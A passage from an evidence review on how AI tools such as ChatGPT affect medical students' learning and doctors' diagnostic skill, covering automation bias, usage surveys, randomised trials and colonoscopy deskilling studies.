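The setting favoured the AI because the researchers used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones. After three months, clinicians may also have changed some diagnoses without any influence from the AI. In 33 readings, they switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with their first answer.

Greater scepticism did not help the most senior clinicians. Otology professors were the most accurate group without AI, at 79%, but they accepted only 66% of the suggestions that differed from their own diagnosis. Senior residents accepted 84%, and with AI they were more accurate than the professors, at 94% compared with 90%. There were only three professors, so this may not apply to experts in general. Scepticism may have caused a similar problem in the autism study, where trained clinicians were right 56% of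 the time when the program's suggestion was right and 68% of the time without the program. However, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Junior residents were right in only eight of the 48 cases (17%) in which they rejected the AI's advice, compared with 14 of 30 (47%) for senior residents and 11 of 26 (42%) for professors. A course that encouraged junior doctors to reject AI advice more often could therefore do harm, unless it also helped them recognise when to do so.

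### Lessons about one model's errors go out of date

Teachers can try to avoid general distrust by showing students the particular mistakes that AI makes, but models change quickly. The studies described so far used models ranging from GPT-3.5, in the Imperial College survey, to GPT-5.4, in Ren's experiment. In Berlin, people who had practised with one kind of failure were no better prepared for another, so students who learn to spot an old model's mistakes may not spot a new model's. None of these studies tested this possibility by teaching people about one model and then giving them wrong advice from its successor.

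Current models also differ in how they fail. In tests that the firm Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%. Teaching students that chatbots tend to invent an answer instead of declining to give one would therefore be useful for those who use GPT-6.2 Astra but would mislead those who use Gemini 4 Argon.

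More accurate models will make fewer errors, but people might catch a smaller share of them. Kücking and colleagues cite a study from outside healthcare in which high reliability and long experience with a system increased users' trust and reduced their performance. Khanna and colleagues expect better models to write more persuasive explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. The Berlin group's largest experiment does not support this worry, since students were no more likely to accept a first wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. But few students accepted one in either case, and 20 correct answers are far fewer than a doctor would see in a year.

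Even if people do become less watchful, patients may be better off with a more accurate AI. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and doctors follow half of its errors, so ten patients get a wrong diagnosis because of it. If a better model is wrong in five cases and doctors follow four of those errors, they follow wrong advice 80% of the time instead of 50%, but the number of patients affected falls from ten to four. A study that reported only the percentages would make the better model look more dangerous.

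However, AI errors are not yet rare on difficult cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the doctors, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

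The study compared the system with doctors but did not test whether doctors could catch its errors. The scores suggest that this would be hard. If the system and the doctor made mistakes independently on the very hard cases, only the system would be right in about 53% of them and only the doctor in about 6%. When only one was right, it would be the system nearly nine times out of ten. A doctor who knew both error rates would therefore have good reason to defer to the system, even in the cases where it was wrong.

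## How do medical students use ChatGPT, and do they learn from it?

Medical knowledge helps doctors catch an AI's mistakes, so it matters whether students gain that knowledge when they study with ChatGPT. Most medical students now use ChatGPT or a similar tool, mainly to have difficult material explained. Randomised trials suggest that LLMs can help students learn, but the evidence is weak. Some trials tested students while they were using ChatGPT, and few tested the same students again weeks later without it.

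### How many students use it, and for what

In most surveys, at least three-quarters of medical students say they have used an AI tool. In Uganda, 76% of 564 students had used one (*Widespread use of ChatGPT and other Artificial Intelligence tools among medical students*, January 2025). In Germany, 76% of students surveyed had used ChatGPT for their medical education (*Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany*). In Austria, 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies or assignments (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026, *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*).

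Survey results vary more on how often students use ChatGPT than on whether they have ever used it. In a Saudi survey, *ChatGPT in medical education*, more than 86% of medical students used ChatGPT often or always, and only about 1% had never used it. Among the 612 medical students in *Patterns of ChatGPT Use and Attitudes Toward AI in Medical Education*, 59% used it at least several times a week. The German students most commonly used it once a week, and more often before exams.

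These percentages are less precise than they look, because students choose whether to answer. In the German survey, 315 students took part but only 84 completed it, and the 76% refers to those 84. The share among all 315 would be 20% if none of the others had used ChatGPT, and 94% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share could be well above or below 76%.

Larger surveys have the same problem. Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues (2026), in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, analysed answers from 435 students of medicine, nursing and other health subjects in Saudi Arabia. They sent the survey link through university email lists, X, WhatsApp and Telegram, so the number of students who saw it, and therefore the response rate, is unknown. Students who already liked AI may have been more willing to respond.

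A more dramatic figure comes from the Spanish medical news outlet Redacción médica. The headline of its October 2026 article *El 94% de los estudiantes de Medicina usa ChatGPT por mala gestión* (2026) states that 94% of medical students use ChatGPT because of poor time management and not academic pressure. This confuses how many students use ChatGPT with why they use it. Even if 94% of the students in a survey used it, that wouldn't mean they all did so because they managed their time badly. The headline and the summary below it also don't identify the study, the country or the number of students, so the figure doesn't support a claim about medical students in general.

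Students mostly use ChatGPT for explanations. In *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, 65 American students kept digital diaries over 21 days in spring 2025, which is probably more accurate than asking them to recall a whole year. They studied for an average of 186 minutes per diary entry and used AI for 36 of those minutes, or 19% of the time. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool, named by 89%. About 75% used AI to simplify difficult concepts and 52% to answer practice questions, but 27% used it to simulate a patient and 10% for spaced repetition (reviewing material at intervals to remember it better).

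Other surveys found more use for written work. In Uganda, the most common academic use was completing assignments (56%), ahead of preparing for tutorials (40%) and exams (35%). *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students* reports interviews with 15 students. Six had ChatGPT write exam-style questions with explanations of the answers. Seven used it for research and essays, and one student liked spending "less time reading tons of papers to find an answer".

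Whether these habits help students learn probably depends on what they replace. A student who didn't understand a textbook may learn something from ChatGPT's explanation that they would otherwise have missed, but one who asks for a summary instead of reading the paper may learn less, even though it saves time.

### What students say about checking answers

Most students know that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In the survey by Almeshari and colleagues, 87% agreed that LLMs were useful to students and teachers, and 75% acknowledged that LLMs might give inaccurate information. Only 18% had attended any formal training on LLMs.

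Fewer surveys cover what students do about the risk. In *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (2026), a national American survey, Xu, Speakman and colleagues found that students who reported a basic or limited understanding of the technology were less likely than others to say they checked its output before using it. Perhaps understanding ChatGPT makes students more careful, but students who consider themselves knowledgeable may also be more inclined to claim good habits.

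*Dual dimensions of artificial intelligence use among medical academia*, a 2025 national survey, found that more students than staff admitted to using AI-generated work without further editing. These students may still have read the work carefully, found nothing wrong and left it as it was.

None of these self-reports measures how much students check ChatGPT's answers, because a student who glances at another website and one who looks up every claim in a textbook can both truthfully say that they check. To measure checking, researchers would need a record of what students looked up after each ChatGPT answer, like the click records from the Berlin simulator. In the Imperial College survey, final-year students judged ChatGPT's answers because the researchers asked them to, so the survey doesn't show how often they would do so when studying alone.

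### A good score with ChatGPT is not proof of learning

To find out whether students learn from ChatGPT, researchers have to test them without it. A score obtained with ChatGPT's help shows what the student and the tool can do together, which is useful to know about a doctor who will always have the tool, but it doesn't show what the student has learned. A test taken without the tool soon after studying does show learning, but students may forget some of it within days, so researchers need a delayed test to measure what they retain.

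Studies of how well ChatGPT does on medical exams provide even less evidence that students learn from it. *Impact of generative AI in medical education in India* (Mateen, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies, which consisted of surveys, interviews and comparisons of exam results. In one, ChatGPT scored 67% on a community medicine exam on which students averaged about 44%. This suggests that its answers were accurate enough to be useful to these students, but none of the 11 studies tested whether students who used ChatGPT learned more.

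Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025) ran a small trial at Georgetown University, reported in *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*. They invited 198 first-year students, and 33 took part. The students had 15 minutes to answer ten multiple-choice questions on pathology, pharmacology, physiology and anatomy. The researchers randomly assigned ten students to use ChatGPT during the quiz, 12 to use Google, PubMed and other websites, and 11 to use lecture materials and electronic textbooks. A week later, everyone took the same quiz again with no help.

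| Average score out of 10 | ChatGPT | Websites | Course materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quiz, with the resource | 9.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Same quiz a week later, with no help | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Students got nearly everything right when they could use ChatGPT, but someone who only copied its answers might have scored as well without learning anything. When they had to work alone, they lost more than a third of their marks. They did about as well as the students who had searched the web, both with these tools and without them, so much of their advantage over the third group may have come from being able to look up answers quickly.

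Kalam and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT gave no advantage in retention, because the differences in the second quiz were not statistically significant. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Based on the published averages, ChatGPT's advantage over course materials has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 4.0 points, after allowing for the three comparisons between groups. The true difference could be anything from nothing to almost half of the available marks. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 72 students to test retention properly.

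The second quiz also doesn't show how much students learned from the first one. The questions covered material the students should already have mastered, and they took no test beforehand, so the ChatGPT group might have been able to answer six questions correctly before the first quiz.

An experiment outside medicine shows that help with a task can even reduce learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. Some used a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, some used a version designed to tutor them by giving hints instead of solutions, and the rest worked without AI. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the tutoring version than without AI.

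The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but its large improvement in practice grades didn't lead to clearly better exam results. A school that looked only at practice grades would have judged both chatbots very successful.

The result may not apply to everything medical students do with ChatGPT. In mathematics, students learn to solve exam questions by solving exercises, so a chatbot that supplies the solutions takes away the practice. A medical student who asks why potassium rises in kidney failure is not necessarily skipping an exercise. The comparison is closer when students have ChatGPT diagnose a practice case or write an assignment, since those tasks are meant to make them reason.

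### What the combined trials show

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive summary of the medical evidence. It is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, and it covers 66 trials with 4,911 students, found in a search up to January 2026. Of these trials, 38 involved LLMs, and the others tested different kinds of AI, such as systems that analyse medical images.

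The trials used different tests, so Lai and colleagues converted their results to a common scale:

standardised mean difference = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

They treated 0.5 as the smallest difference that matters. The table shows their results for LLMs used as personal study aids, for example to answer questions or give feedback.

| Outcome | Trials (students) | Combined effect (95% confidence interval) | Likely range of effects in a new setting |
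|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or motivation | 7 (430) | 0.93 (0.40 to 1.46) | −0.40 to 2.26 |
| Confidence | 7 (609) | 0.91 (0.54 to 1.29) | 0.05 to 1.77 |
| Theoretical knowledge | 12 (955) | 0.53 (0.13 to 0.94) | −0.81 to 1.88 |
| Clinical skills | 9 (609) | 0.49 (0.00 to 0.97) | −0.93 to 1.90 |

An effect of 0.53 would put the average student with an LLM ahead of about 70% of students without one, a worthwhile gain for a cheap tool. But the average effect is a poor predictor of the result at any particular medical school. The last column shows that in a new setting, the average student with an LLM might end up ahead of anywhere from 21% to 97% of students without one.

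Lai and colleagues rated the certainty of all four results as very low, partly because only 15 of the 66 trials adequately concealed the assignment of students to groups. Without concealment, a researcher can see which group comes next and steer keen students into it, perhaps without meaning to. After excluding the seven knowledge trials with a high risk of this problem, the researchers found no significant benefit in the remaining five. The better trials may have found smaller effects, or five trials may have been too few to detect a benefit.

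The choice of comparison can also make AI look more helpful. Four trials compared AI with both standard course materials and online searches. Lai and colleagues used only the comparison with course materials, which is sensible for a review of AI against standard teaching. But in the Georgetown trial, ChatGPT's lead on the first quiz was 3.0 points over course materials and only 0.5 over websites.

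The combined estimate also doesn't separate tests that students took with the AI from tests they took without it. Any trials that let students use the AI during the test, as in Georgetown's first quiz, would raise the estimate for knowledge even if the students had learned nothing.

Other reviews are no more conclusive. Lai and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of 11 trials with 786 participants, which found that generative AI improved practical skills and satisfaction but made no clear difference to knowledge. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez cite a review that found mixed or negative results, particularly when researchers compared AI with established educational resources or let students use it without structured guidance.

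### Trials with clear gains and trials without

One of the most favourable trials used ChatGPT to explain students' mistakes. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Chatbots in University Level Dental Education*, a systematic review, describes how Yilmaz and colleagues tested 110 final-stage dental students in Turkey on diagnosis from X-rays. When students in one group gave a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o produced a learning guide about what they had misunderstood. The other group learned only whether each answer was right. On a 15-question test, the group that received the guides improved by 3.6 points and the other group by 1.3.

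The gain was large, and it appeared in diagnostic performance as well as satisfaction. However, only the ChatGPT group received explanations, so the trial can't show whether students benefited from ChatGPT itself or from being told why an answer was wrong. A teacher's notes or a good textbook chapter might have helped just as much. ChatGPT's advantage is that it can write a different guide for each student in seconds, although experts still had to review its output in this trial. The follow-up lasted one month.

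ChatGPT did less well as a substitute for a teacher. In *Chatgpt vs traditional pedagogy*, researchers randomly assigned 121 medical students who had not yet studied urology to learn about the adrenal glands from ChatGPT, a lecture or both. On a 30-question test, the median score was 10 for students who used only ChatGPT and 12 for those who also heard the lecture. Adjusted for year of study, gender and experience with ChatGPT, the difference was 2.6 points.

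The researchers concluded that ChatGPT loses its potential when students lack background knowledge. This is plausible, since a beginner may not know what to ask. But students who used both methods also had more teaching, so they might have done better whatever the second method was. Even their median score was only 40%, which suggests that none of the methods taught the topic very thoroughly, or that the test was hard.

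In one trial, medical students did better work with a chatbot tailored to their course, but their memory of the material did not clearly improve. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 second-year students prepared one pathology case with the chatbot and another by their usual methods. Teachers marked the students' written preparation and contributions to group discussion higher when the students had used the chatbot, by 0.71 and 0.78 standard deviations respectively. Scores on a delayed knowledge test did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

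Better discussion helps, because students learn from explaining a case to each other. But if the chatbot supplied much of what they wrote and said, higher marks would not mean that they understood the case better. The chatbot also didn't obviously save time, since 16 of the 26 students who wrote comments said that preparing with it took longer.

Using an LLM in more elaborate ways doesn't guarantee a gain. Lai and colleagues include a trial with 88 students in which an LLM wrote teaching material, simulated patients and gave personal feedback. The effect on clinical skills was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.53 to 0.31). In another trial, with 56 students, an LLM that only simulated patients had an effect of 2.53. An effect that large is hard to accept from one small study, but interviewing a simulated patient does let students practise the task themselves, which reading a written summary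 doesn't.

### Small trials, short follow-up and outdated models

Many of these trials were too small to show whether the tool helps. The smallest two in the meta-analysis had 16 students each. If researchers split 16 students into two equal groups and the tool improves scores by half a standard deviation, they have only about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. Even if they observe an improvement of exactly that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.6 standard deviations, a range that includes harm, no effect and a very large benefit.

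A trial would need about 128 students to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The median trial had 63, which gives it roughly a 50% chance. Small trials that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because with so few students only an unusually large difference reaches statistical significance.

Researchers can learn more from a few students by having each try both methods, as *AI Chatbots in Medical Education* (2025) did with 20 first-year students. But what a student learns with the first method may affect how they do with the second. Analysing only each student's results with the first method would avoid this, but Lai and colleagues found that none of the seven trials with this design reported the figures needed to do so.

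A trial can also be smaller than its number of students suggests. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) reports a trial in which 41 final-year students worked through simulated emergencies in teams of four to six, some with ChatGPT and some without. That makes at most ten teams, and one very strong student could lift a whole team's results. Because ChatGPT was available during the exercise, the trial tests whether it helps students do the task more than whether they learn from it.

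Most of the 66 trials in the meta-analysis measured results immediately after the teaching, and only five also tested students between one week and three months later. Twenty-four trials consisted of a single session of less than three hours. No trial measured whether the students later behaved differently in practice or whether patients benefited. Doctors may need a fact a decade after learning it in their first year of medical school, and a test taken right after a session is weak evidence that they will still know it.

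Researchers also often measure whether students like the tool. In the meta-analysis, 36 trials reported students' satisfaction or attitudes, and 26 tested theoretical knowledge. Students almost always knew which group they were in, and those with a new chatbot may have enjoyed the novelty. Higher confidence isn't necessarily a good sign either, since in the trial by Teng and colleagues, wrong explanations raised it as much as right ones.

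Even a score for the quality of students' work can be hard to interpret. In a study by Hu and colleagues, 25 interns received feedback on a patient's admission record from both an AI and a teacher, and another 25 received it only from a teacher. At the end of their placement, the interns wrote another record, which the same AI model marked. The group with AI feedback scored 11.2 out of 20, compared with 9.1 for the other group, after adjustment for earlier scores and the complexity of the case.

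The AI's marks agreed closely with those of two experts on a sample of 20 records, which makes them more credible. But interns who had seen the AI's reports may have learned how to score well with it, and the researchers did not assign the groups at random. The teacher-only group averaged 11.1 on its first records, so its scores seem to have fallen by about two points while the other group's rose by one. Teacher feedback is unlikely to have made the interns worse, so the gap may be partly due to chance or to differences between the patients they wrote about.

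Most of the LLM trials in the meta-analysis used versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now out of date. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, which should help students who learn from its explanations. But it would also do more of an assignment correctly by itself, so students could get higher marks with it without knowing any more. This makes it more important to test students without the tool.

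Results from trials of special-purpose tools may not apply to everyday use, whatever the model, because practising with a chatbot that teachers have adapted to the course is different from opening ChatGPT the night before an exam. In the German survey, 75% of students used no AI tool for studying except ChatGPT.

Hardly any trials have tested whether students notice errors in what an LLM teaches them. *The Forgotten Student*, a review published in October 2026, describes how 16 studies measured learning. Of the seven that focused on knowledge, four used multiple-choice questions about recall and three tested whether students could apply what they knew. Of the six that focused on skills, five observed students performing real or simulated tasks and one asked students whether they had improved. These assessments can show that students learned correct answers, but they weren't designed to test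 whether students would accept an LLM's errors.

Researchers could find out whether students learn a chatbot's mistakes by planting a few errors in its explanations and testing students on the same facts a week later, without the chatbot. They would need a comparison group that saw accurate explanations, because some students would get those facts wrong anyway. After the test, they would have to correct the errors they had taught.

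## Does learning with ChatGPT make future doctors rely on it uncritically?

It might, but the evidence is indirect. The closest studies are short experiments, surveys in which students describe their own thinking, and records of how doctors performed after working with AI. None tracked whether students who had learned with ChatGPT accepted more wrong advice than other doctors once they were in practice.

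### How the habit could form

The argument that it does has four steps. Students start using ChatGPT before they know enough medicine to check its answers. The answers are usually right, so students come to trust it. They use it for much of their thinking, so they get less practice at reasoning for themselves. They then take the habit of relying on it into hospitals, where an AI's mistake can harm a patient.

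Tina Nguyen of the University of Texas Medical Branch made an early version of this argument in a 2024 editorial for *JMIR Medical Education*, *ChatGPT in Medical Education: A Precursor for Automation Bias?* Nguyen worried that students who get right answers from ChatGPT will take this as proof that it is reliable, and will later extend the same trust to AI in hospitals. Nguyen thought young doctors were especially prone to this because they grew up with digital technology and lack clinical experience. Nguyen conceded that there was "no direct answer" to whether training students to use ChatGPT would make them more biased as residents, but thought it likely.

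A 2025 editorial in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*, "Potential risks of GenAI on medical education", put more weight on lost practice. According to the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors' critical thinking*, the editorial warned that long use leads people to trust automated information uncritically, and that handing AI the work of finding and weighing information undermines critical thinking and memory. It described the danger as greater for students and new doctors, who are still learning these skills and lack the experience to question the AI. A medical educator's summary, Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk*, adds that general warnings don't prevent automation bias because its root cause is too much trust. The press release classes the editorial as opinion, so it isn't evidence that the argument is true.

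Two essays made this argument to general readers in 2026. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, wrote in the *Guardian* that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported on their essay in *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). Rachael Bedard, a doctor who also teaches, wrote in the *New York Times* that she uses AI all the time in practice but worries about what it means for students and residents. The Straits Times also ran her essay, as *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026).

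Bajaj and Sakran's distinction is between deskilling, which is losing a skill through reliance on a tool, and never-skilling, which is failing to acquire it because the tool did the work during training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, along with a third, mis-skilling, or learning something wrong from an AI's errors.

### Trust that students can't check

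Many medical students start using generative AI early in their training. Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students’ clinical reasoning*, surveyed 648 Chinese medical students who used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, for their studies. A third were in their first two years, before formal teaching in clinical reasoning began in year three. Wei and Wang recruited only users, so their survey can't show how common early use is. But Siva, Jeyam and Gandhi (2026), in *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students*, found that 695 of 722 undergraduates at a medical college in Tamil Nadu used generative AI.

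A beginner can trust ChatGPT too much even while watching for mistakes. Suppose it gets five questions in 100 wrong and the student notices only one of the errors. The student would think it is 99% accurate when it is 95% accurate. A student who knew more medicine would notice more errors and estimate its accuracy better.

In an essay on Doximity, a network for doctors, one medical student described checking an AI's answer, finding it accurate, and noticing "how natural it felt to trust AI first and verify later". The student was afraid of missing an answer that was almost right, but had not yet caught the AI giving one to a medical question. This is one person's account, and a student who writes about over-trusting AI is probably more alert to the problem than most.

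Studies that measured students' trust give the argument less support. Nguyen linked the belief that AI is always right to students and residents, but most of the students surveyed by Almeshari and colleagues acknowledged that LLMs might be inaccurate. The medical students in the test of ChatGPT's warning label gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, and those at Imperial College rejected its right answers more often than they accepted its wrong ones. But each of these studies questioned students only once, so none can show whether trust grows over years of use. The Imperial students also judged GPT-3.5, which gave them more reasons for doubt than a current model would.

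Nguyen's version also depends on trust spreading from ChatGPT to the AI systems in hospitals, which may not happen. In the Berlin simulator, volunteers who had seen an aid miss alarms still trusted its diagnoses. If students' trust is also specific to one kind of task, a student who relies on ChatGPT for anatomy could still be careful with a hospital's sepsis alert. But many doctors will use a tool similar to ChatGPT at work, so a student who has spent years asking a chatbot medical questions would be continuing the same habit on the ward. According to 凤凰网, Bajaj and Sakran cited internal data showing that about two-thirds of American doctors already use OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians.

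### Less practice at reasoning

BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) uses chest pain to explain what students might fail to learn. In a study of 42.6 million visits to American emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. More than half had a cause outside the heart. A doctor therefore has to think of several explanations and decide which to pursue first. If an AI always lists the explanations, trainees practise comparing them but not coming up with their own.

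Bajaj and Sakran described the same exercise from the trainee's side. Trainees asked to list the possible diagnoses used to struggle, miss some, and learn from the omissions, sometimes with embarrassment. Now they can ask OpenEvidence for a nearly perfect list. Both accounts are plausible, but neither measures how often students skip the exercise or how much worse they reason as a result.

Experiments outside medicine show that people can learn less when they use AI, at least over short periods. Besides the school pupils who did worse in mathematics after practising with a plain chatbot, software engineers learned less with AI in a 52-person trial by the AI company Anthropic. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that all the engineers did a basic coding task with access to the web and instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on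 what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is worrying because people need the same skill to check an AI's work. But the quiz followed a single task, and the engineers had no later chance to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

Most of the evidence linking medical students' AI use to their reasoning comes from questionnaires. Wei and Wang surveyed students three times, about four weeks apart, asking first about dependence on AI, then about critical thinking, and finally about diagnostic thinking. Dependence meant letting AI do thinking that students could do themselves, or feeling uncomfortable without it. After adjustment for how often students used AI, those who scored one standard deviation higher on dependence scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on diagnostic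 thinking.

Although Wei and Wang gave the questionnaires in sequence, they did not measure critical or diagnostic thinking at the start, so they can't tell whether it declined. As they acknowledge, students who already reasoned poorly may have turned to AI for help. The diagnostic thinking scale relies on students' own reports of how they think and doesn't test whether they reach the right diagnosis. A student with low confidence might report both needing AI and thinking badly. The data are also unusually complete. All 648 students answered every question in all three anonymous online surveys, although the researchers had recruited them partly through student groups and friends.

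Wei and Wang also found that dependence on AI was less strongly linked to poor critical thinking among students who rated their AI literacy higher. If literacy caused the difference, training might protect students who rely heavily on AI. But the researchers wrote the literacy questionnaire for this study, and students who say they evaluate AI output carefully will probably also say they think critically.

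Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez cite another survey that linked frequent AI use with less mental effort on complex tasks and slightly lower self-rated critical thinking. They caution that such findings are not direct evidence that AI makes students reason worse.

A study that did follow students over time found the opposite association. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, assessed 372 Chinese medical students at the start, middle and end of a year of hospital rotations, in which they used an AI diagnosis system under senior doctors' supervision. Students who used the system more at the start had higher critical thinking scores a year later, after allowing for their earlier scores. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with critical thinking scores 0.24 standard deviations higher. The researchers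 attribute part of this association to AI literacy, arguing that students who use AI with a supervisor learn to question it, which improves their thinking.

This study has a better design than Wei and Wang's because it measured critical thinking from the beginning. It still can't establish that using the system helped, because it had no group without AI, and keen students may both use new tools and improve faster. The article's figures for the role of literacy are also inconsistent. It reports an indirect effect of 0.142 out of a total of 0.237, which is 60%, but gives the share as 38%.

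The two studies may both be right, because a student who questions an AI's diagnosis alongside a senior doctor uses AI very differently from one who can't start an assignment without ChatGPT. If so, how much students use AI will be a poor predictor of how well they reason. Neither study measured whether students accepted wrong advice, so neither tests the last part of the argument.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

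The best-known evidence that AI can weaken clinical skill comes from colonoscopy. Software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the live video during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had started using it. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

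Each of the 19 doctors had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Lenharo. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, when they had the software only on some days, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%). Sánchez gives the fall as 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

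At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did. The researchers suggested that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the whole fall. Sánchez points out that detection may have been changing anyway, the patients may have differed, and the season may have mattered. A comparison with similar centres that had no software would have helped rule these out. The choice of days could also be a problem, because if the centres used the software more on certain kinds of patient, those who went without it would no longer resemble the earlier group.

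The uncertainty may also be larger than the published interval suggests. Treating all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent reproduces that interval exactly, but only 19 doctors performed them. If a few of those doctors performed worse that winter for unrelated reasons, the overall rate would also have fallen.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it.

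This doesn't refute the Polish study. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a change between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about two. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software (26.7%) than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who hardly rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it.

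Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. This would be reassuring about the doctors' underlying ability, but less so for a hospital that uses AI every day and has an outage, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would still be regular users.

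Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without the software did not decline after it was introduced. But doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that more research was needed to confirm the effect.

### Why experts are a poor guide to students

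Even if the Polish result is correct, it concerns people who had already learned to find adenomas. The researchers suggested that detection may have dropped because these people were paying less attention, and attention can recover quickly. Never-skilling would be different, because a student who has never learned to work out a diagnosis can't recover the skill by concentrating harder. The danger to students could therefore be smaller than the Polish result suggests if lapses of attention explain the drop, or larger if what students miss during training is hard to make up.

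The task differs too, because spotting a growth on a screen mostly requires looking carefully, while a student who uses ChatGPT is usually trying to understand or explain something. AI might also teach beginners what to look for, which experts already know.

To study never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who trained with AI to people who trained without it, while neither group is using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) did this in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* with six new endoscopists, three of whom had trained with AI that highlighted polyps. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained endoscopists also inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, although inspection times were missing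 for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught this group to look thoroughly.

The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, three of whom trained with AI. They were not randomly assigned, and one gifted trainee could account for much of the gap. Even if training with AI made no difference, all three AI-trained doctors would outperform the other three by chance one time in 20. The comparison still shows that doctors can train with AI and perform well without it.

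| Study | Doctors | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | Adenomas: 28.4% before AI arrived, 22.4% while using it on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more: 28.3% before using AI, 27.2% after giving it up |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more: 31.9% before, 36.3% after; no clear change after adjustment |
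| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | Adenomas: 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if trained without |

The results from the less experienced Norwegian doctors also partly test whether doctors learn from the software. Their detection rate rose to 39.5% with the software, but after they stopped using it, they were not clearly better or worse than before they started, once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. The software seems to have helped them only while they used it. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect in either direction.

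None of the colonoscopy studies measured automation bias, since a doctor working without AI has no wrong advice to follow. But a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas would probably also be worse at noticing the ones the software misses, though someone would have to test that.

### Skills that doctors may no longer need

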